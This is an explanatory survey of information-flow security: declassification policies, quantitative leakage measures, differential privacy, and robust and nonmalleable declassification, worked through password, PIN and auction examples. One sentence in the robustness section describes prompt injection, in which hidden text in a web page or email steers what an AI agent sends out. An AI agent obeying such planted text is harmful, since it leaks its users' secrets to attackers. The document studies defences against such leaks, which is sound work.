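The program always takes the first branch, which publishes the square of `h` without any annotation. The definition still accepts the program because the hatch `h * h` comes from the program text, and any two values of `h` with the same square produce the same output.

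This verdict is defensible, because the policy permits the release of the square and the program releases nothing else. But dead code, whether accidental or planted, can make the definition accept a real leak elsewhere in the program, which is why Sabelfeld and Sands record a failure of non-occlusion. Moving the hatches into a separate policy would stop dead code from widening the policy. The definition would still accept the release of a permitted value through an unmarked line, because it does not restrict where a release happens.

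The other test is more troubling, because the program releases something that the policy's author almost certainly wanted to keep secret. Publishing the hash of a password seems reasonable, since a hash function scrambles its input in a way that is hard to reverse. So a programmer might write `declassify(hash(pwd))`. Suppose first that the hash has no collisions, meaning that no two passwords have the same hash. Then this program is secure under the definition:

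```
l := declassify(hash(pwd));
l := pwd
```

Two memories that agree on the hash must also agree on the password, so they produce the same output. The hatch puts every password in a group of its own, exactly as `declassify(pwd)` would.

Real hash functions do have collisions, but Sabelfeld and Sands show that an attacker can work around them:

```
l := declassify(hash(pwd));
if noncolliding(pwd) then l := pwd
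```

Here `noncolliding(pwd)` is true if no other password has the same hash. Suppose the only passwords are A and B, which both hash to 7, and C, which hashes to 9. The program outputs 7 for A and B, but for C it outputs the password itself. Only A and B give the hatch the same value, and their outputs are the same, so the definition accepts the program.

The model leaves out how much computation it takes to reverse the hash. A grouping records which secrets an attacker could tell apart with unlimited computing power, and in that sense a hash without collisions reveals as much as the password. In practice, a hash protects a password only because reversing it takes too long. Encryption raises the same problem. An escape hatch for a hash or a ciphertext therefore permits much more than its author probably intended. The type system that Sabelfeld and Myers built to enforce delimited release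 is stricter than the definition and rejects both the dead-code program and the hash programs. However, it is proved to guarantee only what the definition does.

### Relaxed noninterference

*Downgrading Policies and Relaxed Noninterference* (Li and Zdancewic, 2005) gives each secret a policy, which is a set of functions whose results are public when applied to that secret. For example, the function x ↦ x mod 4 releases the secret's remainder after division by 4. A constant function releases nothing and so represents the label H, while the identity function releases the whole secret and represents L. The program may process the public results further, because doing so reveals nothing more about the secret.

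The label of a value records which steps remain before it becomes public. In one of their examples, the policy permits the release of a secret only through a comparison of the lowest 64 bits of its hash with public data:

```
x := hash(secret);
y := x mod 2^64;
if y = input then output := 1 else output := 0;
z := x mod 3
```

After the first line, the program may release `x` only by taking its lowest 64 bits and comparing them with a public value. After the second line, only the comparison is still required. The test `y = input` performs it, so the result is public and `output` may depend on it. In the last line, `z` gets the label H and must stay secret, because no permitted function starts by hashing the secret and then dividing by 3.

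The guarantee, which Li and Zdancewic call relaxed noninterference, is that one can rewrite a secure program into the form

f(n₁(σ₁), …, nₖ(σₖ))

where σ₁ to σₖ are secrets, each nᵢ is a function from the policy for σᵢ, and f contains no secret variables. All the information that f receives about the secrets thus comes through permitted functions. If every policy contains only constant functions, the program is equivalent to one with no secrets in it, which is noninterference.

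A policy that releases `encrypt(x, y)` for any public key `y` would let an attacker supply their own key and decrypt the result. Li and Zdancewic therefore extend the policies so that a function can refer to other secrets. Such a policy can also release the sum of two secrets without releasing either one.

### When a permitted test reveals everything

For passwords, Li and Zdancewic use a policy that permits comparing the password with any public value. An attacker can exploit it by trying every value in turn:

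```
x := 0;
while not (h = x) do x := x + 1;
l := x
```

The loop uses `h` only in the permitted equality test, so it satisfies the policy. When it stops, `l` contains the password.

The definition allows rewriting a program into an equivalent one, so the policy's guarantee depends on which programs count as equivalent. Under semantic equivalence, two programs are equivalent if they always compute the same result. The search loop computes the same result as `l := h`, so the direct copy also satisfies the policy, and permitting equality tests amounts to permitting the release of the password. The equivalence-relation model leads to the same conclusion, because any two different passwords give different results on some test, which puts each password in its own group.

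Li and Zdancewic avoid this by defining equivalence syntactically. Two programs are equivalent only if a fixed list of rewriting rules can turn one into the other. For instance, the rules can replace a function call with the function's body, but they can't turn `h` into a loop that searches for `h`. The policy therefore accepts the search and rejects the direct copy, although both publish the password.

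The difference between the two programs is speed. A secret of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and the search may have to try all of them. At a billion tests per second, searching for a 64-bit secret would take up to about 585 years. But a four-digit code takes at most 10,000 tests to find, so requiring a search gives almost no protection.

The syntactic reading also has drawbacks. If a policy permits releasing x mod 4, then releasing x mod 2 should be safe too, since anyone can compute it from x mod 4. But a checker accepts x mod 2 only if its rules include the necessary arithmetic. The reading also violates semantic consistency, because replacing code with an equivalent version can change the verdict if the rules do not cover that equivalence. Li and Zdancewic leave open which equivalences give a useful guarantee.

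Sabelfeld and Sands similarly criticize the syntactic version for lacking a clear account of what it guarantees in general. They report Li's suggestion to allow only rewrites that preserve running time, so that no program could leak a secret faster than one that literally used the permitted functions. The published rules don't meet that standard because they follow an evaluation order in which a program computes an argument only when it needs it, while the programs themselves compute arguments first. A rewrite can therefore change a program's running time.

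Delimited release treats the password check more strictly. The hatch in `declassify(g = h)` compares the password `h` with the initial value of the guess `g`, so it permits one comparison per run. A search loop that keeps changing `g` fails the definition, because two passwords that both differ from the first guess give the hatch the same value but lead to different outputs. The limit applies to each run separately, so an attacker who can run the program repeatedly can still find the password by guessing.

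### Abstract noninterference

Giacobazzi and Mastroeni's abstract noninterference adds a limit on what the attacker can observe. The attacker may see only a property of the data, such as its sign or parity, rather than the exact values. The program `l := 2 * h` reveals `h` to anyone who can read `l`, but an observer who sees only the parity of `l` learns nothing, because `l` is always even.

Given a program, the framework can also derive the most powerful observer against whom the program is secure, by hiding as little of the output as possible. Alternatively, it can find the least information about the secret that a policy would have to release for the program to be secure. For `l := h * h`, that is the absolute value of `h`. A designer can then judge whether the release is acceptable without first guessing a policy. In 2005, Li and Zdancewic considered the framework mainly theoretical because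 practical tools would still need a way to write and enforce such policies.

According to Sabelfeld and Sands, a restricted version called narrow abstract noninterference is, in a technical sense, equivalent to grouping values by equivalence relations. The general version can express more, including an attacker who sees only an interval containing the results of a set of runs. Sabelfeld and Sands originally claimed that it could also express "at most one of these two secrets may leak", but withdrew the claim in the later version of their survey.

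## Measuring how much is released

Escape hatches and groupings specify which facts about a secret a program may release. A policy can also limit how much the program releases, for example to at most two bits per run. The study of such limits is called quantitative information flow. These limits suit programs like the password check, where some leak is unavoidable and a small one is tolerable. However, they need a measure of leakage that reflects what an attacker can do with the leak.

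### Shannon leakage and min-entropy leakage

Both measures start from a prior, which gives the probability of each value of the secret before the attacker sees any output. The older measure uses the entropy that Claude Shannon introduced in the 1940s:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

This is the average number of bits it takes to transmit the value of X with the best possible code. A secret with N equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ N, so a random 32-bit number has 32 bits. Shannon leakage is the drop in entropy once the attacker sees the output:

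Shannon leakage = H(h) − H(h | l)

Here H(h | l) is the entropy that remains in `h` once `l` is known, averaged over the possible outputs. A program that copies the last five bits of the 32-bit number into `l` leaks 5 bits and leaves 27. If the program is deterministic, the leakage equals the entropy of the output, H(l). Clark, Hunt and Malacaria showed that this entropy is zero exactly when the program satisfies noninterference.

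An average suits an engineer who will use a communication channel many times. An attacker may see only one output and then act on it, as *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out, and what matters to that attacker is the chance of guessing the secret. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, therefore built a measure on that chance. The vulnerability V(h) is the probability of the secret's likeliest value, and so the attacker's best chance of guessing it in one try. V(h | l) is the same chance after the attacker sees the output, averaged over the possible outputs. Then

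min-entropy leakage = log₂ ( V(h | l) / V(h) )

and each bit of leakage doubles the attacker's chance.

### A four-digit PIN

Suppose a PIN is equally likely to be any of 10,000 codes. The attacker tries 4071 and the program answers yes or no. The Shannon leakage is the entropy of that answer:

(1/10,000) log₂ 10,000 + (9,999/10,000) log₂ (10,000/9,999) ≈ 0.0015 bits

For min-entropy leakage, the attacker starts with a chance of 1 in 10,000. With probability 1/10,000 the answer is yes and the attacker knows the code. Otherwise 9,999 codes remain, and a guess among them succeeds with probability 1/9,999. The overall chance is

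1/10,000 + (9,999/10,000) × (1/9,999) = 2/10,000

which is twice the original chance, so the check leaks 1 bit. That may sound like a lot for a secret of 13.3 bits, but it stands for a rise from 0.01% to 0.02%.

If the attacker tries 99 different codes, the program either accepts one of them or refuses them all, so there are 100 possible outcomes. The attacker's chance of then naming the PIN is 100 in 10,000, or 1%, and the min-entropy leakage is log₂ 100, about 6.6 bits. The Shannon leakage is only about 0.15 bits, which leaves 13.1 bits of uncertainty. A bank that took those 13.1 bits to mean a chance of about 1 in 9,000 would underestimate the risk by a factor of 90.

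The gap can be far wider. Smith compares two programs, shown here for a random 64-bit secret. The first publishes the whole secret if it is divisible by 8:

```
if h mod 8 = 0 then l := h else l := 1
```

The second always publishes the last nine bits:

```
l := h mod 512
```

| Program | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage | Chance of guessing `h` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole secret, one time in eight | 8.2 bits | about 61 bits | about 1 in 8 |
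| Last nine bits, every time | 9 bits | 9 bits | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |

The second program is worse by Shannon leakage, although the first reveals the secret in one run out of eight. Shannon entropy gives a lower bound on the average number of guesses an attacker needs, but that average is a poor guide here. It is about 7 × 10¹⁸ guesses for the first program, yet the attacker still succeeds on the first guess one time in eight.

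### The capacity bound

A deterministic program with n possible public outputs sorts the secrets into n groups, one for each output. An attacker who sees the output does best to guess the likeliest secret in its group. V(h | l) is therefore a sum of n terms, each the probability of the likeliest secret in one group. None of these terms can exceed V(h), the probability of the likeliest secret overall. So

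V(h | l) ≤ n × V(h), and the min-entropy leakage is at most log₂ n.

If all secrets are equally likely, every term equals V(h) and the program leaks exactly log₂ n bits, which is the case Smith proved. The upper bound of log₂ n bits holds for any prior. It also holds for Shannon leakage, since a variable with n possible values has at most log₂ n bits of entropy.

A program's capacity is its largest leakage over all priors. If the program makes random choices, we can compute its capacity by finding the highest probability of each output under any secret, adding these probabilities, and taking the base-2 logarithm of the sum. Each probability is at most 1, so a program with n possible outputs still leaks at most log₂ n bits.

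A designer can use the bound without analysing how the program computes its outputs. A program restricted to four possible outputs can leak at most two bits per run, and the same calculation applies to an AI agent that must choose from a fixed list of replies. But the count must include everything the attacker can observe. If a yes-or-no answer can arrive after any of eight distinguishable delays, the attacker can observe 16 combinations of answer and delay, so each run can leak up to four bits.

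The bound is less informative about a series of runs. The test `h = g` and the comparison `h >= g` both have two outputs, and both leak 1 bit of min-entropy about a random PIN. Yet 14 well-chosen comparisons find any PIN, because each one halves the remaining candidates, while after 14 equality tests the attacker's chance of guessing the PIN is only 15 in 10,000. Smith observes that k equality tests produce at most k + 1 groups, whereas k comparisons can produce 2ᵏ. Shannon leakage is 0.0015 bits for the equality test and 1 bit for a comparison that splits the PINs evenly. Min-entropy leakage is therefore a better measure than Shannon leakage of the risk from one guess, but it predicts poorly what repeated tests will reveal.

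### Attackers with other goals

Smith's third program replaces the last three bits of the 64-bit secret with ones and publishes the result. This always leaves eight possible secrets, and the min-entropy leakage is 61 bits, almost the same as for the program that publishes the whole secret one time in eight. An attacker with eight guesses will always succeed against the third program but will usually fail against the one-in-eight program. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the one-in-eight program may be more dangerous, because the attacker can tell from its output when it is safe to guess.

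Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, deal with this by making the attacker's goal part of the measure. A gain function g(w, h) gives the attacker's reward for making guess w when the secret is h. Vulnerability becomes the best expected reward,

V_g(h) = max over w of Σ p(h) g(w, h),

and g-leakage is the logarithm of the ratio between its values after and before the output. A reward of 1 for the exact secret and 0 for anything else gives min-entropy leakage again. Other functions can reward a guess that is close to the secret, or one that gets part of it right.

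For a cash machine that allows three attempts, a guess can be a set of three codes, with a reward of 1 if the set contains the PIN. Before any output, the attacker's chance of success is 3 in 10,000. Learning the result of one extra check first raises it to 4 in 10,000, so the check leaks log₂ (4/3), or about 0.4 bits, compared with 1 bit for the attacker with a single guess.

Shannon entropy fits the same framework, according to *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016). The g-capacity is never larger than the min-entropy capacity, whatever the gain function, a result known as the "miracle" theorem and restated in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*. A cap on the number of outputs therefore limits g-leakage even if the designer doesn't know what the attacker wants.

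### What the number of bits leaves out

One program might reveal whether a patient was born on an even day, and another whether the patient has HIV. Both programs leak one bit if yes and no are equally likely for each question. A gain function could give the diagnosis more weight, but someone has to decide which facts matter, and that decision is again a policy about what information may be released.

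The result also depends on the prior. Suppose one customer in ten chooses 1234 and the rest choose evenly among the other codes. An attacker's first guess then succeeds 10% of the time before any output. Checking 1234 raises the chance of naming the PIN afterwards to about 10.009%. Compared with uniformly chosen PINs, the min-entropy leakage falls from 1 bit to about 0.0013 bits, while the Shannon leakage rises from 0.0015 to about 0.47 bits. The min-entropy leakage falls even though the PINs are easier to guess, because it measures only how much the output improves the attacker's chance of guessing the PIN. A designer should therefore look at the remaining vulnerability as well as the leakage.

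The attacker's prior may be wrong, too. An attacker might be 90% sure that a password is A and give B and C 5% each, when it is really C. If the attacker tries A and the program rejects it, B and C become equally likely from the attacker's point of view, and the attacker's entropy rises from about 0.57 bits to 1 bit. A measure based on uncertainty would record a negative leak, even though the attacker now gives the true password a probability of 50% instead of 5%. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider therefore measure how accurate the attacker's beliefs become in *Belief in Information Flow*.

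Averaging leakage over all outputs hides bad cases. In Smith's election example, each voter chooses between two candidates at random and the system publishes the tally. With six voters, the tally raises the chance of guessing every vote correctly from 1/64 to 7/64, a leak of about 2.8 bits. But a tally of six to zero reveals every vote. Judging a program by its worst output is too strict, since a password check would then score as badly as a program that publishes the password. Researchers are still looking for a good way to measure the leak from a single output, most recently in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025).

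### How releases add up

If one release has n₁ possible outputs and another has n₂, the two together have at most n₁ × n₂, so their limits in bits add up. In the credit-card attack, each purchase stays within a limit of 13.3 bits (four digits), but four purchases leak all 53.2 bits. A policy on how much is released therefore has to limit the total as well as each release.

Averages can combine to expose one person. Suppose a company announces that its ten employees earn 50,000 on average. One of them leaves, nobody else's pay changes, and the company announces a new average of 48,000. Anyone can now work out what the leaver earned:

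10 × 50,000 − 9 × 48,000 = 500,000 − 432,000 = 68,000

Exact average salaries for 500 employees, and then for the 499 who remain after one leaves, together reveal the leaver's salary, though neither average does by itself. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, call this a differencing attack. Requiring a minimum number of people in each average wouldn't help, because the attack works on large groups too. Dwork and Roth also think it is impractical to check each new question against the earlier ones. A refusal to answer can itself reveal something, and if the query language is rich enough, there may be no algorithm that can decide whether two questions form such an attack.

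### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what the public sees. A randomised release M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two databases x and y that differ by one person's record, and for any set S of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S].

With ε = 1, adding or removing one person's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

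The randomness is essential. Any useful deterministic release gives different outputs for some pair of databases. If the first database is changed into the second one record at a time, the output must change at some step. The databases just before and after that step differ in only one record. An attacker who knows all the other records, and knows that the database is one of these two, can determine the remaining record from the output.

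The usual method adds random noise in proportion to the most that one person can change the answer, divided by ε. If no salary exceeds 100,000, one person can change the company's total by at most that much, so with ε = 1 the noise added to each total averages 100,000 in size. Subtracting the two totals gives 68,000 plus two such errors, which tells an attacker very little about the leaver. The values of ε add up over repeated releases, so ε reaches 2 for each of the nine people who appear in both totals. The database's owner can set a budget for the sum and stop answering when it runs out. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) tracks a similar total for a language model's answers about a private document.

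The noise makes results less accurate, especially for small groups. An error of 100,000 in the total shifts the average of ten salaries by 10,000, which makes the figure nearly useless, but it shifts the average of 10,000 salaries by only 10. If the company publishes an average every month for a year on a total budget of 1, each release gets a twelfth of the budget and twelve times the noise. Some sets of questions need much less noise. Dwork and Roth calculate that one could count 10,000 different first names in the 2010 US census with ε = 1 and, with 95% probability, have no count wrong by more than about 12. The counts don't have to split the budget because each person has only one first name and so affects only one count.

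As a release policy, differential privacy suits data where the general pattern can be made public but the individual records must stay secret. It doesn't hide the pattern, so it wouldn't help a company keep its average salary secret. Similarly, if a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may then charge a smoker more, whether or not that smoker took part in the study.

Large technology firms and the US Census Bureau use differential privacy, but NIST, the US standards agency, warns that a lack of standards makes vendors' promises hard to judge. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives NIST's advice on assessing them. The strength of a guarantee depends on both the value of ε and what counts as one record. In a social network, for example, if each friendship counts as one record, a release may hide whether any single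 friendship exists and still reveal a good deal about a person with hundreds of friends.

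## Controlling who can influence a release

Limits on the content and quantity of a release don't stop an attacker from choosing which permitted release takes place, as the customer did in the credit-card attack. A policy against such attacks has to specify who may perform a release and who may influence one.

### Owners and their readers

The decentralised label model, which Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov introduced in 1997, settles who may perform a release. A label in this model names the owners of the data, and each owner lists the people who may read it. Suppose Alice and Bob both contribute figures to a report with the label

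{Alice: Carol; Bob: Carol, Dave}

A reader needs permission from every owner, and owners implicitly permit themselves. Only Carol can read the report, because Alice hasn't listed Dave, and Alice and Bob haven't listed each other. When a program combines data, the result keeps every owner's list.

Any code may make a label stricter by removing readers or adding an owner. Relaxing a label is a declassification, and only code that an owner has authorized to act for them may add readers to that owner's list. If Alice's code adds Dave to her list, he can read the report, since Bob already permits it. Alice's code can't change Bob's list. The model needs no central security officer, so it suits systems whose users don't fully trust one another.

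Ownership doesn't stop an attacker from steering the owner's code, a danger that Sabelfeld and Sands describe as hijacking the release mechanism. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, use a program like this one:

```
if x then l := declassify(h)
```

An attacker who can set `x` decides whether the release happens, and one who can get some other secret copied into `h` decides what the program releases. In both cases, the ownership check passes if the code executing the declassify command runs with the authority of the owner of `h`.

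### Robust declassification

In 2001, Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed a stronger condition, robust declassification, for abstract state machines. Myers and colleagues later adapted it to a programming language. It compares what passive and active attackers can learn:

*A program is robust if any two starting memories that differ only in their secrets, and that look the same to a passive attacker watching the program run, also look the same to every active attacker.*

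Consider the program

```
p := u * s
```

where `s` is secret, `p` is public, and `u` is untrusted and starts at zero. The table shows the value of `p` for two secrets.

| | s = 5 | s = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Passive attacker leaves `u` at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active attacker sets `u` to 1 | 5 | 9 |

Only the active attacker can tell the two secrets apart, so the program isn't robust. Delimited release would accept the same program with `u * s` as an escape hatch, because its definition doesn't restrict who sets `u`.

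The credit-card example fails the test for the same reason. Two cards both begin 1234 but differ after that, and an untrusted variable `i` holds the position of the first digit to release. When `i` is 1, the program logs 1234 for both cards, but an attacker who changes `i` to 5 can tell them apart. If the program always releases the last four digits, the attacker can't change which digits are released, so the release is robust. Prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or email steers what an AI agent sends out, is active influence of this kind.

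A program can be robust even if what it releases is unwise. The program `p := s` is robust because every attacker learns the whole secret without doing anything. As Sabelfeld and Sands put it, the definition treats any leak as intended unless an active attacker can affect it. The definition doesn't depend on the declassify commands, so adding or removing one can't change whether a program is robust. Myers and colleagues present robustness as one part of a security policy, to be used with others. It simplifies the rest of the review, because a reviewer who knows that a program is robust only has to check what it reveals when the attacker does nothing.

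A type checker can enforce robustness with two restrictions. The data going into a declassify command must be trusted, and so must everything that determines whether the program reaches the command. The first stops an attacker from swapping another secret into `h` in the example above, and the second stops an attacker from controlling `x`.

### Qualified robustness

The password check isn't robust. If the guess starts as 0000, a passive attacker sees a refusal whether the password is 4071 or 9356. An active attacker can change the guess to 4071 and tell the two passwords apart. A login screen has to accept guesses from untrusted people, so this influence over what is released is unavoidable.

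Myers and colleagues allow for it by endorsing the guess:

```
l := declassify(endorse(g) = h)
```

They then weaken the definition to qualified robustness, which treats endorse as if it could return any value. This definition compares the sets of outputs that are possible for different secrets. Since the endorsed guess could be anything, both answers are possible for every password, so no attack can distinguish one password from another and the program satisfies the definition.

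Pretending that an endorsed value could be anything is reasonable if an attacker really can set it to anything just before the endorsement. But the definition makes the same assumption when the attacker has no such control. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that these imaginary values can make dead code reachable, and that the dead code can then mask a real leak. In this small example, `t` and `x` are secret variables:

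```
t := endorse(0);
if t = 42 then x := endorse(0) else x := u * s;
p := x
```

When the program runs, `t` is always 0, so the program publishes `u * s`, just like the program that failed the robustness test. Under qualified robustness, however, `t` might be 42. In that case `x` could be anything, and `p` could take any value whatever `s` and `u` are, so the definition does not detect the leak. Qualified robustness therefore fails non-occlusion, although the original definition satisfies it.

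### Transparent endorsement and the sealed-bid auction

Endorsement also needs a limit of its own. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, show what can go wrong in a sealed-bid auction between Alice and Bob, run by an auctioneer whom both trust:

1. Alice sends her bid with a label that lets anyone read it only if both she and Bob agree.
2. The auctioneer endorses the bid, so that Alice can't change it on her own, and broadcasts it in protected form.
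3. Bob sends a bid with the same secrecy.
4. The auctioneer endorses and broadcasts Bob's bid.
5. The auctioneer declassifies both bids.

Bob can't read Alice's bid, but he can still set

```
bob_bid := alice_bid + 1
```

If Alice bids 500, Bob's bid becomes 501, and if she bids 700, it becomes 701, so he always wins at the lowest possible price. The assignment breaks no secrecy rule, because both variables are equally secret. It is also possible in practice, because some encryption schemes, called malleable, let anyone turn an encrypted number into the encryption of a related number without learning either. Changing data as a function of something one can't read is called mauling.

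The declassification in the last step satisfies the robustness rule, since both bids are trusted by then. The mistake is in step 4, where the auctioneer endorses Bob's bid as if Bob had chosen it himself. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore require endorsement to be transparent, meaning that a program may endorse information only if the people who supplied it could have read it. Bob couldn't read a bid that depends on Alice's, so the auctioneer may not endorse it.

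The remedy is to make the bids less secret. If only Alice can release her bid and only Bob can release his, the type checker rejects `bob_bid := alice_bid + 1`, because Alice's information would flow into a variable that Bob can read. Bob then has to choose his own number, which the auctioneer can safely endorse.

The password check can go wrong in the same way. If the programmer labels the guess secret, faulty or malicious code can pass the stored password itself as the guess, and an attacker who doesn't know the password can log in. Cecchetti and colleagues note that a checker written this way satisfies the typing rules of Jif, a version of Java with information-flow labels. Labelling the guess as readable by the person who typed it prevents this.

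An older example, which they take from Wittbold and Johnson, leaks a secret through a one-time pad. A program picks a random secret bit x, sends it to a user H, receives a number y from H, and publishes x ⊕ (y mod 2), where ⊕ is exclusive or. The random bit is supposed to hide the last bit of y. But if z is another secret bit and H's reply is z ⊕ x, the program publishes

x ⊕ (z ⊕ x) = z.

The reply y is secret and untrusted, so the program must endorse y before it may influence a declassification, but transparent endorsement forbids the program from endorsing y.

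### Nonmalleable information flow

Nonmalleable information flow combines robust declassification with transparent endorsement. Its formal definition compares four runs, one for each combination of two secrets and two attacks. Noninterference needs only two runs, because changing the secret is enough to reveal a leak. Checking whether an attacker influenced the leak requires changing the attack as well.

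Leaving some technical conditions aside, the two halves are:

- **Robust declassification:** if s₁ and s₂ look the same to the public under a₁, they also look the same under a₂.
- **Transparent endorsement:** if a₁ and a₂ have the same effect on trusted data when the secret is s₁, they also have the same effect when it is s₂.

The flawed auction violates the second condition. Let Bob's attack a₁ be "bid one more than Alice" and his attack a₂ be "bid 501". If Alice bids 500, the auctioneer endorses a bid of 501 under both attacks. If she bids 700, the auctioneer endorses 701 under a₁ and 501 under a₂. Alice's secret bid therefore determines whether Bob's choice between the two attacks affects trusted data.

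In this simple form, the conditions work only for programs that use one kind of downgrading. An attacker's input may influence later releases after a legitimate endorsement, as a password guess does, and a former secret may influence later endorsements after a legitimate declassification. The full definition therefore compares runs up to a given point only if the earlier downgrades gave the same results in each run. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that every program their type system accepts satisfies this definition, including programs that use both kinds of downgrading.

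### Data must be at least as trusted as it is secret

Nonmalleable information flow has to hold against every attacker, and checking a program separately against each one would be impractical. Ren, Acay and Myers (2025), in *An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference*, describe the conservative rule that type checkers use instead: data may be downgraded only if it is at least as trusted as it is secret. In other words, everyone who could have influenced the data must also be able to read it. For a single attacker, the rule gives four cases:

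| Data | What a program may do with it |
|---|---|
| Public and trusted | Use it freely |
| Secret and trusted | Declassify it |
| Public and untrusted | Endorse it |
| Secret and untrusted | Neither |

A program can't escape the last case by endorsing the data first and declassifying it afterwards, because the rule forbids the endorsement.

In the flawed auction, reading Bob's bid requires the authority of both Alice and Bob, but only Bob vouches for it. The checker rejects the endorsement because the bid is more secret than it is trusted. In the corrected auction, only Bob's authority is needed to release his bid, and he alone vouches for it, so the checker accepts the endorsement. After the auctioneer endorses both bids, the result of comparing them has the combined secrecy and combined trust of Alice and Bob, and the auctioneer may then declassify the winner.

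The rule assumes that attackers can read whatever they can change. Without this assumption, a checker would have to account for an attacker who controls all the data but can't read any of it. Almost everything would then be both secret and untrusted, and Ren and colleagues point out that the rule would reject essentially every downgrade. They consider such an attacker, malicious but not curious, unrealistic.

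Whether the rule allows a release also depends on who trusts whom. In Yao's Millionaires' Problem, Alice and Bob want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. The comparison depends on both their secrets, and either of them could have influenced it by entering a false figure, so the rule forbids its release. This is a sensible default, since Bob could enter any amount to find out whether Alice has more. If the program declares that Alice and Bob trust each other to follow the protocol, their integrity labels become equivalent and the rule allows the release. Ren and colleagues prove that adding such a declaration never makes a secure program insecure, because it removes some attackers from consideration. The guarantee then depends on whether Alice and Bob behave as declared.

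### Comparing real attackers with weaker ones

The 2017 definition depends on records of the declassify and endorse commands a program runs, so it isn't fully extensional. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, replace it with a definition that depends only on the program's behaviour. They borrow the method from cryptography, where researchers often prove a system secure by showing that a powerful attacker can achieve nothing that a much weaker one couldn't.

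For a program p, the definition requires that

*for every real attacker A there is an ideal attacker B such that, from every starting memory, p running with A behaves the same as p running with B.*

"Behaves the same" covers both the program's trusted outputs and whatever the attacker reveals. Suppose a real attacker reads a variable that always holds 42 and announces its value. An ideal attacker who can't read anything can match this attack by announcing 42. If the variable held a secret, the ideal attacker couldn't know what to announce.

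Each security property corresponds to a different set of limits on the ideal attacker. A *passive* attacker changes nothing. An *incurious* attacker reads nothing while the program runs. A *nonmauling* attacker may overwrite untrusted data, but only with values of its own, and not with a function of data already in the program. Kanniwadi and Myers define the four properties as follows:

| Property | Ideal attacker's power to change data | Ideal attacker's power to read data |
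|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Passive | Incurious |
| Robust declassification | Passive | May read public data |
| Transparent endorsement | Nonmauling | Incurious |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Nonmauling | May read public data |

In `p := u * s`, a real attacker can set `u` to 1 and announce the value of `p`, which is the secret. A passive attacker sees only 0 and can't make the same announcement, so the program isn't robust. In the flawed auction, the real Bob bids one more than Alice whatever she bids. A nonmauling Bob has to supply a single number, which can't beat Alice by one both when she bids 500 and when she bids 700. The auction therefore violates nonmalleable information flow under this definition as well.

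The old and new definitions disagree, for example, about a version of the flawed auction that still endorses the bids but always returns 0. The new definition accepts this program because mauling a bid achieves nothing. The old definition rejects it because the endorsements still appear in the record of the run. The new verdict is easier to defend, since no observer could distinguish this program from one that only returns 0. It also fits the principle of semantic consistency more closely, because commands that have no effect no longer change the verdict.

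The new definition also gets rid of an awkward exception for what Cecchetti and colleagues call inept attacks, in which an attacker learns less than they could have. Consider

```
if s then p := u1 else p := 1 - u2
```

where `s` is a secret true-or-false value and the untrusted variables `u1` and `u2` start at zero. A passive attacker sees 0 if `s` is true and 1 if it is false, and so learns the secret. An attacker who sets `u1` to 1 and leaves `u2` alone sees 1 in both cases and learns nothing. A simple four-run definition would reject the program, because one attack hides the secret and another reveals it. The 2017 definition needs extra conditions to exclude the clumsy attack. In the real-ideal version, the passive attacker knows `s` and can work out what any active attacker would have seen, so the program passes without an exception.

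### Reviewing only the downgrades

Programmers who use information-flow type systems often assume that they only need to audit the declassify and endorse commands. Kanniwadi and Myers prove a theorem that justifies this assumption. They define a downgrade-restricted attacker, who can only supply a value for an endorse command to accept and read the result of a declassify command. The theorem is that, for any program their type system accepts, every real attacker is equivalent to some downgrade-restricted one. The real attacker may also read public variables and modify untrusted ones throughout the run, but gains nothing by doing so.

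The proof constructs the restricted attacker by giving it private copies of the real attacker and of the parts of the program that don't depend on secrets, which it runs alongside the actual program. At each declassify command it copies the released value into its own memory, and at each endorse command it supplies the value that the real attacker would have supplied. It can therefore predict everything the real attacker would see. About 5,000 lines of proof in Rocq, a proof-checking system, verify the result.

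A restricted attacker never mauls, so every program that the type system accepts satisfies nonmalleable information flow. If such a program has no endorse commands, the restricted attacker can't change anything, so the program is robust. If it has no declassify commands, the attacker can't read anything, so its endorsements are transparent. If it has neither, it satisfies noninterference. Harmless downgrades, such as declassifying data that the attacker could already read, don't count as endorse or declassify commands here.

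If a password checker passes the type system, the theorem means that an attacker can only submit guesses and read the answers. Calculations of how much a series of guesses reveals therefore still hold even if the attacker can tamper with untrusted variables at any point. But reviewers can only use the theorem to find where to look, and they still have to judge each downgrade.

The result covers groups of people who distrust one another. If one of them, Bob, turns malicious, the matching ideal attacker must have only Bob's powers. The result assumes that trust relationships and the attacker's powers stay fixed during the run, and it covers only programs that make no random choices. It does not account for what an attacker can learn when a program hangs.

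### Leaks through whether a program makes progress

Many definitions of secure information flow ignore hanging because it is hard to control. The resulting leak can be large. In this program, `h` is a secret whole number, zero or above, and `l` is public:

```
l := 0;
while true do
    (while l = h do skip;
     l := l + 1)
```

An observer sees `l` count up from 0 and stop permanently at `h`. A progress-insensitive definition, which ignores leaks through whether a program continues, accepts the program because every value the observer sees would also have appeared for larger secrets. A progress-sensitive definition rejects it. Type systems for the stricter kind usually require public loop conditions or forbid publicly visible actions after a loop with a secret condition, which rules out many ordinary programs.

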